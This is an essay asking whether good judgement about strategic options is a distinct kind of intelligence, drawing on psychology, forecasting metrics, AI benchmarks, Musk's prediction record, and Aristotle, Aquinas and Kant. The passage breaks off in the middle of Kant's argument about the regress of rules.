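# Is Good Judgement About Strategic Options a Distinct Kind of Intelligence?

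## What the question means

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Psychologists mostly use the word for a general mental ability that shows up in many kinds of test, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) often use it for success in reaching goals. Some people use it for foresight, meaning good judgement about which courses of action are open, how hard each is and where each leads. The idea is old. Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, held that the fundamental faculty in intelligence was judgement, "otherwise called good sense, practical sense, initiative". *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) includes this remark among its ten definitions of human intelligence. Yet Binet's test gave the child thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and comparing weights, and never required the child to decide which problem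 was worth solving.

Suppose an engineer can repair any fault her colleagues bring her. When she decides for herself what to do, she spends two years perfecting a machine that no customer wants, moves to a firm whose one big contract is about to lapse, and sues her landlord for less than her lawyer charges. Her neighbour, who runs a café, is slow with percentages and leaves the spreadsheet to his niece. But he notices that evenings bring in more than lunches, guesses that his landlord would rather cut the rent than look for a new tenant, and turns down a second site that later ruins the person who takes it. Many people would call the engineer the more intelligent of the two, but some would choose the café owner. The question is whether "intelligent" is the right word for what they admire in him, and whether it is anything more than ordinary intelligence combined with knowledge of cafés.

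### The parts of foresight

Foresight in this sense has three parts: seeing which options exist, estimating how difficult each would be, and anticipating its results. Someone who does all three well has an accurate picture of the strategic landscape, meaning the options open to a person with a given aim, what each requires, the obstacles to it, and its likely results. This skill is broader than predicting events, since a person could forecast elections well without thinking of anything to do about them.

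Most laboratory research on decisions leaves out how people come up with options, because the experimenter supplies them. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013) point out in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* that in everyday life people have to come up with their own. Someone who misses a train, for example, has to think of ways to spend the wait. The paper defines an option as a mental representation of a candidate for goal-directed action, something a person is considering but has not yet decided on. An option can therefore be impossible to carry out. A visitor to Amsterdam who considers seeing the *Night Watch* tomorrow, not knowing that the museum will be closed, has an option with zero feasibility.

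A person's list of options can therefore fail to match the landscape in two ways, by including courses that do not exist and by omitting good ones that do. Omissions are harder to notice, since nobody weighs up an option that never came to mind. *Option generation in decision making* (Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä, 2015) makes a similar point about people who represent a problem too narrowly. It also describes an unsettled dispute over how people generate options, in which some psychologists stress memory and executive control and others stress a wider search for ideas. If option generation depends mostly on memory, the café owner's gift may come largely from having seen many cafés.

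A difficulty estimate is a judgement of how likely a given agent is to complete a course of action, and how much effort and other resources that would take. The definition has to include the agent. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, accepts the philosopher Gwen Bradford's claim that nothing is difficult in itself, only for some agent or class of agents. People call climbing Everest difficult without saying for whom because they tacitly have human beings in mind. The violinist Jascha Heifetz could play Paganini's caprices without effort, while a person who has just lost their dominant hand finds it hard to tie their shoelaces.

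Bradford measures difficulty by the intense effort an activity requires. Von Kriegstein objects that this leaves out cases like Olympic diving. Most spectators could not perform most of the dives however hard they tried, yet some dives are still more difficult for them than others. So for at least one kind of difficulty, a low probability of success is the better measure. Von Kriegstein requires success to be improbable for a broad class of people, because the aim is to explain why Lionel Messi's goals are greater achievements than an amateur's. Someone deciding what to do needs to know their own chance of success. They also need to know the effort required, because a course that is nearly certain to succeed may still take more effort than the result is worth.

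Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, put the probability half of this into a formula that they borrow from psychological testing. Give each agent a capability θ and each task a difficulty β on the same scale. Then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)).

An agent whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. With one more unit of capability, the chance of success rises to about 73%, and with one unit less it falls to about 27%. But the formula only partly captures how difficulty depends on the agent. It treats a task with a higher β as harder for everybody. In practice, repairing a gearbox is easy for the engineer and hopeless for the café owner, while haggling over a lease may be the other way round.

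Even on this simplified scale, difficulty is hard to judge in advance. Krsteski and Meyer fitted the model to the results of 497 AI agents on 5,230 tasks, then tried to predict each task's difficulty from features such as its description, without using any agent's attempts at it. The rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect match) was 0.40 when similar tasks were available for training, and 0.23 on unfamiliar sets of tasks. They also found that a predictor that assigned the same difficulty to every task still ranked successful attempts above failed ones about 72% of the time, because it had information about which agents were strong. Good predictions of success can therefore hide poor judgement of difficulty, and this can happen with people too. A capable person who expects to succeed at most things will usually be right, but may have no idea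 which jobs are hard.

Experience alone does not solve the problem either. People tend to underestimate how long a task will take even when they know that similar tasks ran late, which psychologists call the *planning fallacy*. *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* sets out one explanation, that people focus on the details of the current task and ignore their own record.

Anticipating results is also a separate matter. The engineer may be right that she can win her lawsuit but still end up worse off for winning. *Construction and Validation of an Anticipatory Thinking Assessment* (Geden, Smith and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar skill, anticipatory thinking, as deliberately exploring the alternative states a situation could be in. The paper calls this skill "related to but distinct from prediction" because it covers a range of possible futures, not only the most likely one. Its definition excludes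 planning, so anticipatory thinking is narrower than foresight.

### Rival senses of "intelligence"

**General cognitive ability.** People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. A full IQ battery typically has 11 to 17 measures of abilities such as memory, arithmetic and spatial reasoning, and researchers repeatedly find one common factor that accounts for about half of the variance in scores, according to the summary in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. This factor, called general cognitive ability or *g*, describes how the scores are related but doesn't explain why.

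**Goal achievement.** Legg and Hutter mathematically define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. They regard it as the effect of whatever capacities produce that ability, such as reasoning and planning, so foresight would be at most one of those capacities. The physicist Max Tegmark defines intelligence as the "ability to accomplish complex goals". Vastola (2025), in *What is intelligence?*, adds "under constraints" to shift attention from an imaginary book with the right answer to every situation to agents with limited time, memory and information.

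**Efficiency in learning.** In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over some scope of tasks, with respect to priors (what the system starts with), experience, and generalization difficulty (roughly, how far the tasks go beyond what it has already met). If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get a similar amount of practice at tasks that neither could have known in advance, the more intelligent one is the one that ends up more skilled. A highly skilled system can still have very little intelligence in this sense, because a developer can give it any level of skill at chess through enough training or hand-coded knowledge.

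Chollet offers this definition as a useful one for research, not as the "one true" definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, questions whether the broad everyday notion of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, but grants that learning efficiency is one manifestation of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which sorts definitions of artificial general intelligence into families, raises the concern that a benchmark built on Chollet's idea may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

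The current benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), brings Chollet's sense of intelligence closer to foresight. It puts the test-taker into small, unfamiliar games without instructions or a stated objective. The player has to explore, build a model of how the game works, infer what counts as winning and plan how to win. The score depends on how few moves this takes compared with human players. Finding out what one can do and where it leads is a good part of foresight. But the designer of each game fixes the winning condition beforehand, so the engineer would probably do very well without ever having to judge whether the game is worth playing.

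### Calibration and the Brier score

The café owner's three good choices could have been luck. To tell judgement from luck, we need many judgements that can be scored against what happens, which usually means judgements stated as probabilities. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 80% of the things the forecaster called 80% likely should come true.

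Calibration is not enough. If it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell rainy days from dry ones. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with an outcome counting as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. This forecaster's squared gap is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 on each rainy day and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 on each dry day, which gives a score of (3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.21. A forecaster who gives a 0% chance of rain every day is right on seven days out of ten but has a worse score of 0.30.

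The example comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), the paper that introduced the score. It compared a constant forecast of 30% with ten actual forecasts for days of which three were rainy. The constant forecast scores 0.21 and the actual forecasts about 0.10 (Brier counted rain and no-rain separately, which doubles the figures to 0.42 and 0.19). The actual forecasts did better because they gave rain a high probability on the wet days and a low one on the dry days. Choosing between options requires this second skill, which statisticians call resolution. If three in ten of the café owner's schemes succeed and he gives every new scheme a 30% chance, he is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help him decide which scheme to try.

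Raw scores are also hard to compare, since anyone can score well on easy questions. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters whose results Epoch AI republishes, adjusts its scores for difficulty and rescales them so that 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess. Such adjustments don't help measure option generation, because a Brier score covers only the questions somebody thought to ask.

### Three tests of distinctness

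Whether foresight is "distinct" from general cognitive ability, or from success in reaching goals, depends on what would count as showing it. Three tests are worth keeping apart:

- **The conceptual test.** Can the concepts be separated?
- **The test in agents.** Do the abilities come apart in real people or machines?
- **The predictive test.** Does measuring one add predictive power once the other is known?

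To pass the conceptual test, we need only describe a coherent case of an agent who has one thing and lacks the other. Kalis and colleagues carefully distinguish options from goals and plans in this way. "Start exercising daily" can be any of the three, depending on its role in the decision. An option is still under consideration, while a plan involves some commitment. The examples of the engineer and the café owner show that foresight and problem-solving are conceptually distinct, because both stories are coherent. Foresight and goal achievement are also conceptually distinct, since a prisoner may see exactly what ought to happen next but be unable to bring any of it about.

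But a coherent story is cheap. Height and arm span are different concepts, and in most adults they come to nearly the same number. No study of the two definitions would reveal that; somebody has to get out a tape measure. In the same way the engineer is easy to imagine and might be rare. Where such people do exist, the cause might be stubbornness, or a love of machines for their own sake, in which case her choices were not mistakes by her own lights. (Whether good judgement also requires good aims is a further dispute, and one on which Aristotle's notion of practical wisdom takes a side.)

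The test in agents allows for degrees of distinctness. On the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, a standard map of human mental abilities, *g* sits above nine broad abilities, such as short-term memory and processing speed, and more than a hundred narrow ones. *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* explains that the broad abilities all correlate with *g* but remain partly distinguishable from one another. Foresight could likewise be partly distinguishable from other abilities without being independent of *g*.

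Showing that foresight is a distinct ability requires a way to measure it. A new measure should correlate with tests of related skills (convergent validity) and much less with tests of different ones (discriminant validity). Geden and colleagues reported support for both in a study of 210 people, who had ten minutes per topic to list uncertain developments and their impacts. But the result concerns imagination about the future more than judgement about it, because raters scored the answers for originality, detail and creative connection, and a list could score well on all three even if nothing on it happened.

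Legg and Hutter note that an intelligence test should predict something beyond performance on its own questions, such as later academic results. The predictive test here is stricter in one way, because the measure must improve a prediction that already uses the rival measure. Whether it does will depend on what is being predicted. If we already know someone's height, their arm span doesn't help predict whether they will hit their head on a door frame, but it helps a good deal in predicting whether a jacket's sleeves will fit. So two abilities may really be distinct in people even if measuring both doesn't improve a particular prediction.

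The predictive test can also mislead in the opposite direction, by suggesting a separate ability where there is none. If a tape measure is imprecise, measuring someone's height twice will better predict whether they can clear a door frame, because averaging the two readings cancels some of the error. Tests of mental ability are imprecise too. When adding a foresight test to an IQ score better predicts how well people's decisions turn out, the foresight test may be measuring a separate ability, or it may just be a second measure of *g*.

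## The view that intelligence is foresight

The best-known statement of this view comes from Elon Musk, who said that "the right metric for intelligence is probably the ability to predict the future", in a remark that the app Medial reposted. Musk would test a claim that a person or an AI system is very intelligent by looking at how good its predictions are. If they are poor, he said, "it's not that smart". According to Gapingvoid's *How to Predict the Future* (2025), Donald Trump posted a shorter version in April 2025, which called the ability to predict the future the best definition of intelligence rather than a metric for it.

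A good metric for intelligence need not define it, just as a thermometer reading can indicate a fever without being the fever itself. Prediction could be a good metric simply because people with high *g* happen to forecast well. But Musk also said "You're as intelligent as you can predict the future well", which comes close to equating intelligence with prediction.

Some researchers already use the metric. Prophet Arena, a platform built by Haifeng Xu's group, has language models forecast live events in politics, economics and sport, and scores the probabilities they give. Xu compares it to "an IQ test for LLMs" (large language models) in the University of Chicago's account of the project. A model may have memorised the answers to any fixed exam, but it cannot have memorised the outcomes of future events. That is a good reason to test models on forecasts, whether or not intelligence is foresight.

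### The argument from animals

The academic case for the view starts with animals. An animal has to keep its energy and temperature within limits, and the food it needs for this often moves. Because nerves and muscles are slow, by the time a lion has seen an antelope swerve and has changed direction, the antelope is somewhere else. The lion does better to run to where the antelope is going to be. An animal has to predict whenever its surroundings change faster than it can react, and it eats more often when its predictions are more accurate.

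How accurately an animal needs to predict depends on the obstacles it faces. It can jump over a fallen tree or walk round it, so a rough idea of the tree is enough. Another animal is a harder obstacle because it makes predictions of its own. The antelopes that survive are the ones whose swerves are hard to predict, so the remaining antelopes are harder for lions to catch. Bacteria around hot vents on the ocean floor have plenty of food and few obstacles, so they have had little need for prediction.

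The theory separates how intelligent an animal is from how general its intelligence is. *Portia*, a jumping spider with a brain that would fit on the head of a pin, hunts other spiders. It plucks at a spider's web in varying rhythms until it finds one that keeps the owner calm. It can also spot a lure from a raised perch, climb down and take the correct roundabout route to it, even when it can no longer see the lure. In one experiment, almost all the spiders did this on their only attempt. *Portia* predicts other spiders very well, but there is little evidence that it learns much, and it has almost no means of extending that skill to anything else.

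City finches solve problems better than country finches and are better at dropping a learned rule when the rewards change. On this theory, both kinds of finch are intelligent because both predict their surroundings accurately, but the city birds' intelligence is more general because a city keeps changing. General intelligence is largely the ability to separate a pattern from the details of the place where the animal learned it and use it elsewhere, with some loss of precision. It also includes trying out actions in working memory, which uses less energy than carrying them out.

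The evolutionary argument gives good reason to think that natural selection favours prediction, but weaker reason to think that intelligence is prediction, since selection favours good eyesight for much the same reasons. Defenders of the theory claim only that accurate prediction approximates intelligence, and they grant that it leaves out self-control, motivation and practical skill. Support for the stronger claim comes from the idea that perception, attention and memory help an animal to predict, and that prediction helps it to choose what to do. But if that is right, it seems odd to identify intelligence with prediction rather than with choosing well, which all the other abilities serve.

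### From prediction to foresight

An animal that cared only about accuracy could sit in a dark burrow, correctly predict darkness, and starve. How useful a prediction is depends on what the animal could do in response.

People can also predict a choice without knowing whether it is a good one. Suppose a town has to secure its water supply, and its council is fond of dams. Someone who knows the councillors well may correctly predict that they will build a reservoir, but have no idea whether they should. To know that, they would have to judge what would happen if the town built the reservoir and what would happen if it did something else. The town will only do one of these things, so most of the judgements behind a good choice can never be checked against an outcome.

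Prediction alone is also a weak measure because many events are close to random, however good the forecaster. AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* likens most forecasting questions to predicting next month's weather. The newsletter cites a comparison on American football, baseball and Hollywood box-office revenue, in which prediction markets very narrowly beat a simple poll or a very basic statistical model. On questions like these, a brilliant forecaster and a sensible one get nearly the same score.

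Grand predictions about the distant future have the same problem. A post at Econlib discusses the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who was obviously intelligent but whose predictions failed, and remarks that nobody can make such predictions well over such a long timeframe. By Musk's test, Asimov was not that smart. A defender of the test could reply that everyone fails at this, so we can't judge Asimov in particular by his failure. That seems only half right, because although nobody could have known the answers, a good forecaster would have recognized this and spread the probability over more outcomes.

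Foresight avoids some of these difficulties because it concerns the agent's own options. The idea fits into a short formula. An agent wants something that is worth V. It has thought of a set of possible courses, A. Each course *a* in that set has some chance of success, p(*a*), and a cost, c(*a*), which the agent pays whether or not the course succeeds. The agent picks the *a* in A that maximises

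p(*a*)V − c(*a*).

Foresight is the quality of A, p and c together. The cost c includes bad side effects. The value V comes from outside the formula, so an agent with a foolish goal could still have excellent foresight about how to reach it.

Say the town values a secure water supply at 120, in whatever units it also uses for costs. There are three ways to get one:

| Course | Chance of success | Cost | Net value |
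|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir | 0.3 | 100 | 0.3 × 120 − 100 = −64 |
| Pipeline | 0.8 | 40 | 0.8 × 120 − 40 = 56 |
| Leak repair | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 × 120 − 10 = 98 |

The town can hire one of two advisers. Ruth's estimates are perfect, but she never thinks of repairing leaks in the town's existing pipes. She recommends the pipeline, and the town gets 56. Omar does think of leak repair, but he rates every chance 20 percentage points too low. He values leak repair at 74, the pipeline at 32 and the reservoir at −88. He recommends leak repair, and the town gets the full 98, because his underestimates don't change how well the repair works.

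Yet Ruth would beat Omar in a forecasting contest. His probabilities are off by 0.2, which adds a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04 to his expected Brier score on every question, while Ruth has no such penalty. If intelligence is measured by prediction, the town should hire Ruth.

The numbers are invented, and others would make her mistake less serious. If leak repair cost 50, its net value would be 58, and failing to think of it would lose the town only 2. But the example does show which errors matter. Omar's pessimism lowers the value of every course by the same 24, so it doesn't change their order. If he underrated only leak repair, he would choose wrongly once he put its chance of success below 0.55, where its net value falls to the pipeline's 56. That is an error of more than 35 percentage points, but a much smaller one could change his choice if the two courses were closer in value.

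Thinking of more options helps only someone whose estimates are good enough to reject the bad ones, which is why the formula needs p and c as well as A. A third hypothetical adviser, Lena, thinks of everything the others did and also of cloud seeding, which costs 5 and has a 5% chance of working. She believes the chance is 95%, so it looks to her like the best option, with a net value of 109, but the town can expect only 1. The more options a person considers, the more likely it is that the top one ranks first because they overrated it, a problem decision analysts call the optimizer's curse.

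### Plans with several steps

The town can try leak repair first and build the pipeline if that fails. If the pipeline's chances stay the same, this plan is worth 98 + 0.1 × 56 = 103.6, more than any single course in the table. Finding the plan only requires noticing that two listed courses can be tried in sequence, not inventing a new one.

The number of possible plans grows quickly with the number of steps. With ten choices at each of six steps, there are a million (10⁶) different sequences. An adviser who could judge any plan perfectly in one minute would need almost two years to judge them all. So she needs a way to search for good plans as well as the ability to predict their results.

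Prediction does make the search shorter. If the adviser can recognise seven of the ten choices at each step as hopeless, only 3⁶ = 729 sequences remain, and she will be done in about twelve hours. A rough sense of which beginnings lead nowhere can therefore be worth more than exact forecasts of complete plans. (It is also how people miss good options, since a choice that looks hopeless at the first step may be the start of the best path.)

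Slight optimism about each step also inflates the estimate for a long plan more than for a short one. If each of six steps has a 90% chance of success and the steps are independent, the whole plan has a 53% chance. Somebody who thinks each step has a 95% chance will expect 74%. For a two-step plan, the same optimism raises the estimate from 81% to 90%. Unlike Omar's pessimism, this optimism can therefore change which plan looks best.

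### The prophet who does nothing

Critics of Musk's definition point out that it would count a prophet as intelligent even if he foresaw a disaster and did nothing. They argue that such a man is informed but not intelligent, because intelligence also requires strategy and the capacity to act. For example, a chess player who knew the opponent's next move would still have to find a good reply.

These cases are a serious problem for bare prediction, but less so for foresight, since the chess player who can't find a reply has a poor A, and the prophet may have nothing in A at all. The remaining case is a prophet who sees what he could do, judges it correctly and still does nothing. He may be in prison, or nobody may listen to him, as with Cassandra in Greek myth, who foresaw the fall of Troy but was cursed by Apollo so that no one believed her. Neither obstacle makes a prophet less intelligent.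 If he is free to act and still doesn't, the fault seems to be in his will. People say that such a man knew better, which implies that they don't blame his judgement.

This reply works, but if acting is no part of intelligence, a person's results are only indirect evidence of it. From the outside, a lazy man with excellent foresight looks just like a man with none, so somebody would have to ask him what he expected and what he thought he could do. Defenders who avoid this problem by making action part of the definition face a different objection, that they have confused intelligence with power.

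### Prediction without gain

In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) compares six definitions of intelligence, including IQ, reward optimisation and learning efficiency, and finds that predictive ability explains a great deal and is well suited to testing. But Chen argues that it does not explain how predictions lead to behaviour or benefit. Chen therefore proposes the Extended Predictive Hypothesis, which defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately combined with the ability to benefit from those predictions, called "gainability".

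An example from Prophet Arena illustrates what Chen is after. o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance of winning a match when the market price implied 11%. Toronto won, and a bet on the club returned nine times the stake. One win can't show that 30% was the right figure, but if it was, the bet was worth about 2.7 times its price on average, because the market price was too low. If the market price had also implied 30%, the forecast would have been just as accurate, but betting on it would have made no profit on average.

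Foresight already includes much of what Chen wants to add. Noticing that there is a bet to place is option generation, and comparing the odds with the price is a matter of p and c. Foresight doesn't include carrying out the plan, and defenders of the view have good reason to leave that out. A surgeon with steady hands can do more with a correct diagnosis than a surgeon with a tremor, but steady hands don't make her more intelligent. Money also lets people do more without making them more intelligent. Chen can reply that money doesn't count because gainability is an ability, but that reply doesn't rule out steady hands, which are also an ability.

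### Mathematicians and artists

The Lindy Newsletter's *Predicting the Future* remarks that of course Musk would define "smart" this way, since he made his fortune by betting on futuristic technologies. Suspicion about his motives doesn't show that the definition is wrong, but it does raise the question of whether the definition fits people whose work has little to do with the future. A mathematician who proves a theorem about prime numbers hasn't predicted anything in the ordinary sense, yet most people would call her intelligent more readily than they would an entrepreneur.

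Defenders can reply that searching for a proof is also a choice among paths. At each step the mathematician could try several lemmas, most of which lead nowhere. She has to think of the promising ones (A), guess which will work (p), and decide whether a route to the theorem (V) is worth another year (c). This describes a large part of mathematics well.

This view of intelligence is too broad. The engineer who can repair any fault also chooses among paths. When she traces a noise in a gearbox, she lists possible causes, judges which is likeliest and picks the cheapest test. If proof search counts as foresight, so does this, and the engineer has plenty of the foresight she was supposed to lack. "Foresight" then becomes another word for problem-solving. If defenders keep the word for large choices about what to do, they can still contrast the engineer with the café owner, but the mathematician's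 proofs no longer count as foresight.

They could instead say that the engineer has foresight about gearboxes but not about her career, much as *Portia* is clever about spiders. This seems to me the most natural reading, and it is a significant concession.

If a person can have good foresight in some areas and poor foresight in others, then "intelligence is foresight" does not equate intelligence with a single ability that people have more or less of. Defenders of the view would need to show that skill in one area is correlated with skill in another.

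To judge how much it matters if a definition of intelligence excludes the mathematician, Chen borrows a standard from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a scientific definition may depart from everyday usage if it is useful enough. Zoologists, for example, made the word "fish" more useful by excluding whales. But Carnap also required the new concept to fit most of the cases in which people used the old one. Excluding whales was a small loss, whereas a definition of intelligence that excluded mathematicians would leave out some of the clearest cases.

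Artists are harder to fit into this view. A painter anticipates what the next stroke will do to the picture, but she often finds out what she wants only by painting it. The formula can't rank anything without a V. Finding V is the difficult part for a painter who is still working out what would make the picture good, and improving A, p or c won't supply it.

### Musk's missed dates

Musk presents himself as better than most people at predicting the future, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. Greenberg and Travis M. tested this in *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, written for the website Clearer Thinking. They searched his posts and news reports for predictions, and used an AI research tool to find more. They kept those whose stated or implied deadline had passed, except for trivial ones and ones that Musk could make true just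 by deciding to. Of the remaining 43, 7 came true on time, or about 16%. He did no better on the businesses he knows best, where 2 of 17 predictions about Tesla and cars came true on time, and 2 of 10 about SpaceX.

A low score might only mean that the questions were hard, as Greenberg and Travis M. acknowledge. But Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he tries to set deadlines at the 50th percentile, so that he will be late half the time. By that standard his record is poor. For half his predictions to have come true on time, the search must have missed 29 that did and none that came true late. If he gave each date a 50% chance, his Brier score is 0.25, the same as for someone who answers 50% to every question. A listener who gave each date a 16% chance would have scored better, at about 0.14.

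The 43 predictions amount to fewer than 43 separate mistakes, though. Fortune (2024) notes that Musk said for years that self-driving Teslas were imminent, and a person who renews a late promise every year is repeating one mistake. Counting misses this way also doesn't distinguish a forecast that comes true two years late from one that never comes true, although the first is a much smaller error for somebody deciding what to build. In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, counts that as a miss, and treats Musk's newer forecast, that AI will do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, as the old one with a later date. The newer forecast is narrower, since it leaves out physical work, and its deadline has not passed.

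By his own definition, Musk would not be especially intelligent, yet he helped to pioneer mass-produced electric cars and reusable rockets. Either the definition is wrong or the dates he predicted are a bad sample of his judgement.

Musk's dates may be a bad sample of his forecasts. Marcus suspects that they serve to drive up share prices, in which case we can infer little from them about what Musk privately expects. Musk told Patel that work expands to fill the schedule, so that a job with a five-year deadline takes five years. A date that makes engineers finish a ten-year job in seven is useful even though it is wrong. But this defence is hard to reconcile with his claim that he gives each date an even chance. He has misdescribed the dates unless he believes them, in which case he is badly calibrated.

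A better defence is that dates are only a small part of foresight. Someone who thinks everything will take half as long as it does may still rank projects correctly, as Omar did. Musk's account of how SpaceX chose the material for Starship, its largest rocket, is about options. The company began with carbon fibre but made very slow progress. The material needed either an oven bigger than any that existed or a slow cure at room temperature, and the engineers struggled to make even a small section without wrinkles. Musk ruled out the aluminium-lithium alloy used in the earlier Falcon 9 because it is hard to weld, and then considered steel. At room temperature, steel looks about twice as heavy as carbon fibre for the same strength. But Starship's fuel and oxidiser are extremely cold, and at those temperatures certain stainless steels are about as strong for their weight as carbon fibre. The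 raw material costs a fiftieth as much, and welders can work on it outdoors. Steel also withstands more heat, so the rocket needs less heat shielding and ends up lighter.

Steel was much like leak repair, an old and cheap option that was missing from the list. Early American Atlas rockets had used steel tanks. The story is also Musk's own, told afterwards, and he draws a less flattering lesson from it: "It was dumb not to do steel" from the start.

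His optimism is also unlikely to be as harmless as Omar's gloom. A builder who is too optimistic about each step will overrate long plans most, so he will tend to take on harder projects than he realises. If he has enough money to survive the delays, some of these may pay off enormously, while a rival with the same habit and less money goes bankrupt in the second year. Defenders who point to the rockets and ignore the forecasts are therefore measuring results, which can't show on their own that the builder's foresight was good.

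A fairer test would record which options a person considered, and what they expected of each, before anyone knew the outcome. Nobody has such a record for Musk, but what he told Patel about trying to cut American government spending suggests that it would be uneven. He found it extremely difficult to remove even what he regarded as obvious waste, because the people who lost payments complained so effectively. He said, "Perhaps I should have known better," and many people who know less about steel than he does could have predicted the difficulty.

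## The view that practical judgement is an ability of its own

Aristotle held that skill in making things does not guarantee good judgement about what to do. Musk, for example, seems to have shown much better judgement in choosing a metal for a rocket than in cutting a government's spending. Aristotle and several later philosophers also argued that judging what to do is a different ability from theoretical intellect, which grasps proofs and general laws. If they are right, a person can have a great deal of one and little of the other, and a test of abstract reasoning will not measure foresight.

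### Why the young can master geometry

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle divides the reasoning part of the soul in two. One part contemplates things that cannot be otherwise, such as the truths of geometry. The other deals with things that can be otherwise, and only this part deliberates, since nobody deliberates about what cannot be changed. Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is an excellence of the deliberating part. A person who has it deliberates well about how to live, not only about a limited matter such as health. Aristotle's example is the Athenian statesman Pericles.

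Aristotle infers that the rational soul has two parts because it thinks about two kinds of object, those that can be otherwise and those that cannot, and he holds that the soul knows things through some likeness to them. The argument is weak, because people see stars and bread with the same eyes, and the same intellect might study triangles and plan a harvest. The division is also awkward for a modern reader, because epidemics and the weather can be otherwise too, and there are sciences of both.

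He does better with examples. Thales and Anaxagoras, two early Greek philosophers, knew remarkable and difficult things but not what was good for themselves, so people called them wise but not practically wise. Some animals do have practical wisdom of a sort, because they show a "power of foresight" about their own lives. On this view, the spider *Portia*, which plans a route to its prey, has a little of the practical wisdom that Thales lacked.

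Thales may be a bad example, though. In the *Politics*, Aristotle tells a story about Thales, whom people taunted for being poor. Thales worked out from the stars that the next olive harvest would be large, hired all the local olive presses cheaply during the winter, and rented them out at his own price when the harvest came. Aristotle concludes that philosophers could easily be rich but care about other things. If so, Thales was able to make money but wasn't interested in it, and the same may be true of many unworldly scholars.

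Better evidence comes from the young, who can become good at geometry but never seem to have practical wisdom. Aristotle's explanation is that practical wisdom deals with particulars as well as universals, and people learn about particulars only through long experience. Someone who knows that light meat is wholesome, but not which meats are light, will be worse at keeping people healthy than someone who just knows that chicken is wholesome. Mathematics deals with abstractions, so a bright boy can grasp it without much experience.

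The fact that there are still prodigies in mathematics and chess but none in diplomacy doesn't show that practical wisdom is a separate ability. Aristotle goes on to ask why a boy can become a mathematician but not a physicist, and suggests the same answer, that the principles of physics come from experience. Physics is theoretical even in his own scheme, so his contrast is between subjects that need experience and subjects that don't, rather than between practical and theoretical subjects. A critic can accept everything he says about the young and still conclude that practical wisdom is ordinary intelligence combined with experience.

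However, experience may give people more than facts. Aristotle says that it gives older people "an eye", so that they see correctly what they cannot prove, and he advises listening to their unproved opinions as carefully as to proofs. Someone who knows that all heavy water is bad to drink still has to recognise that the water in this jug is heavy. Aristotle compares this to seeing that the figure in front of us is a triangle, which we do without deduction.

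### The chief part of prudence

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas adopted Aristotle's concept of practical wisdom, calling it prudence. In *The Summa Theologica*, he lists eight parts of it: memory, understanding, docility, shrewdness, reason, foresight, circumspection and caution. Memory matters because human affairs follow no strict laws, so people have to learn what usually happens from many remembered cases. Docility is readiness to be taught, which prudence especially needs because situations vary endlessly and no one can consider every particular alone. Shrewdness is the ability to find the right view by oneself, and is the part closest to option generation.

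In *Whether foresight should be accounted a part of prudence?*, Aquinas argues that foresight is the principal part of prudence. Prudence arranges means towards an end. Nobody can change the past, and the present is fixed while it lasts (as long as Socrates sits, he is necessarily sitting), so prudence deals with future events that could go either way and that human action can influence. Foresight directs what a person does now towards something distant, and the other seven parts serve it. Aquinas adds that prudence gets its name from *providentia*, the Latin for foresight.

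He considers the objection that foresight may be merely theoretical, since it is a kind of seeing, and replies that, properly speaking, it concerns only practical matters. A sailor who takes in the sails before a squall shows foresight in this sense, but an astronomer who predicts an eclipse does not, however accurate the prediction. Defenders of Musk's definition have to draw much the same distinction when they retreat from prediction to foresight.

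Aquinas also explains better than Aristotle where people need to deliberate. In *Question 47. Prudence, considered in itself*, he assigns to prudence the matters that have no fixed way of reaching the end. Constructing a syllogism follows set rules, so it needs only skill. Medicine and navigation are also skills, but their means are uncertain, so doctors and sailors have to deliberate. He thinks animals of one species all pursue their ends in the same way, but the means open to people vary so much with the person and the situation that no one can be born knowing them.

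By this criterion, the boundary between theory and practice is a matter of degree. Checking a proof follows fixed rules, but searching for one does not. Aquinas partly allows for this, because he grants that the decision to pursue a theoretical question falls under prudence even though the answer does not. Defenders of the foresight view can therefore reasonably claim that deciding whether a theorem is worth another year of work takes foresight, while checking its proof does not. The choice of which lemma to try next is still hard to classify.

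### The regress of rules

The most rigorous argument in this tradition is Immanuel Kant's. In *The Analytic of Principles*, part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he calls the understanding the faculty of rules, and judgement the faculty of telling whether a particular case falls under a given rule. He then argues that rules alone can never do the work of judgement. Suppose an official follows the rule that a town which loses too much water should repair its pipes before it builds anything new. The argument runs as follows:

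1. To use the rule, she has to decide whether this town loses too much water.
2. Suppose she decides by consulting a second rule, that a loss of more than a fifth of the supply is too much.
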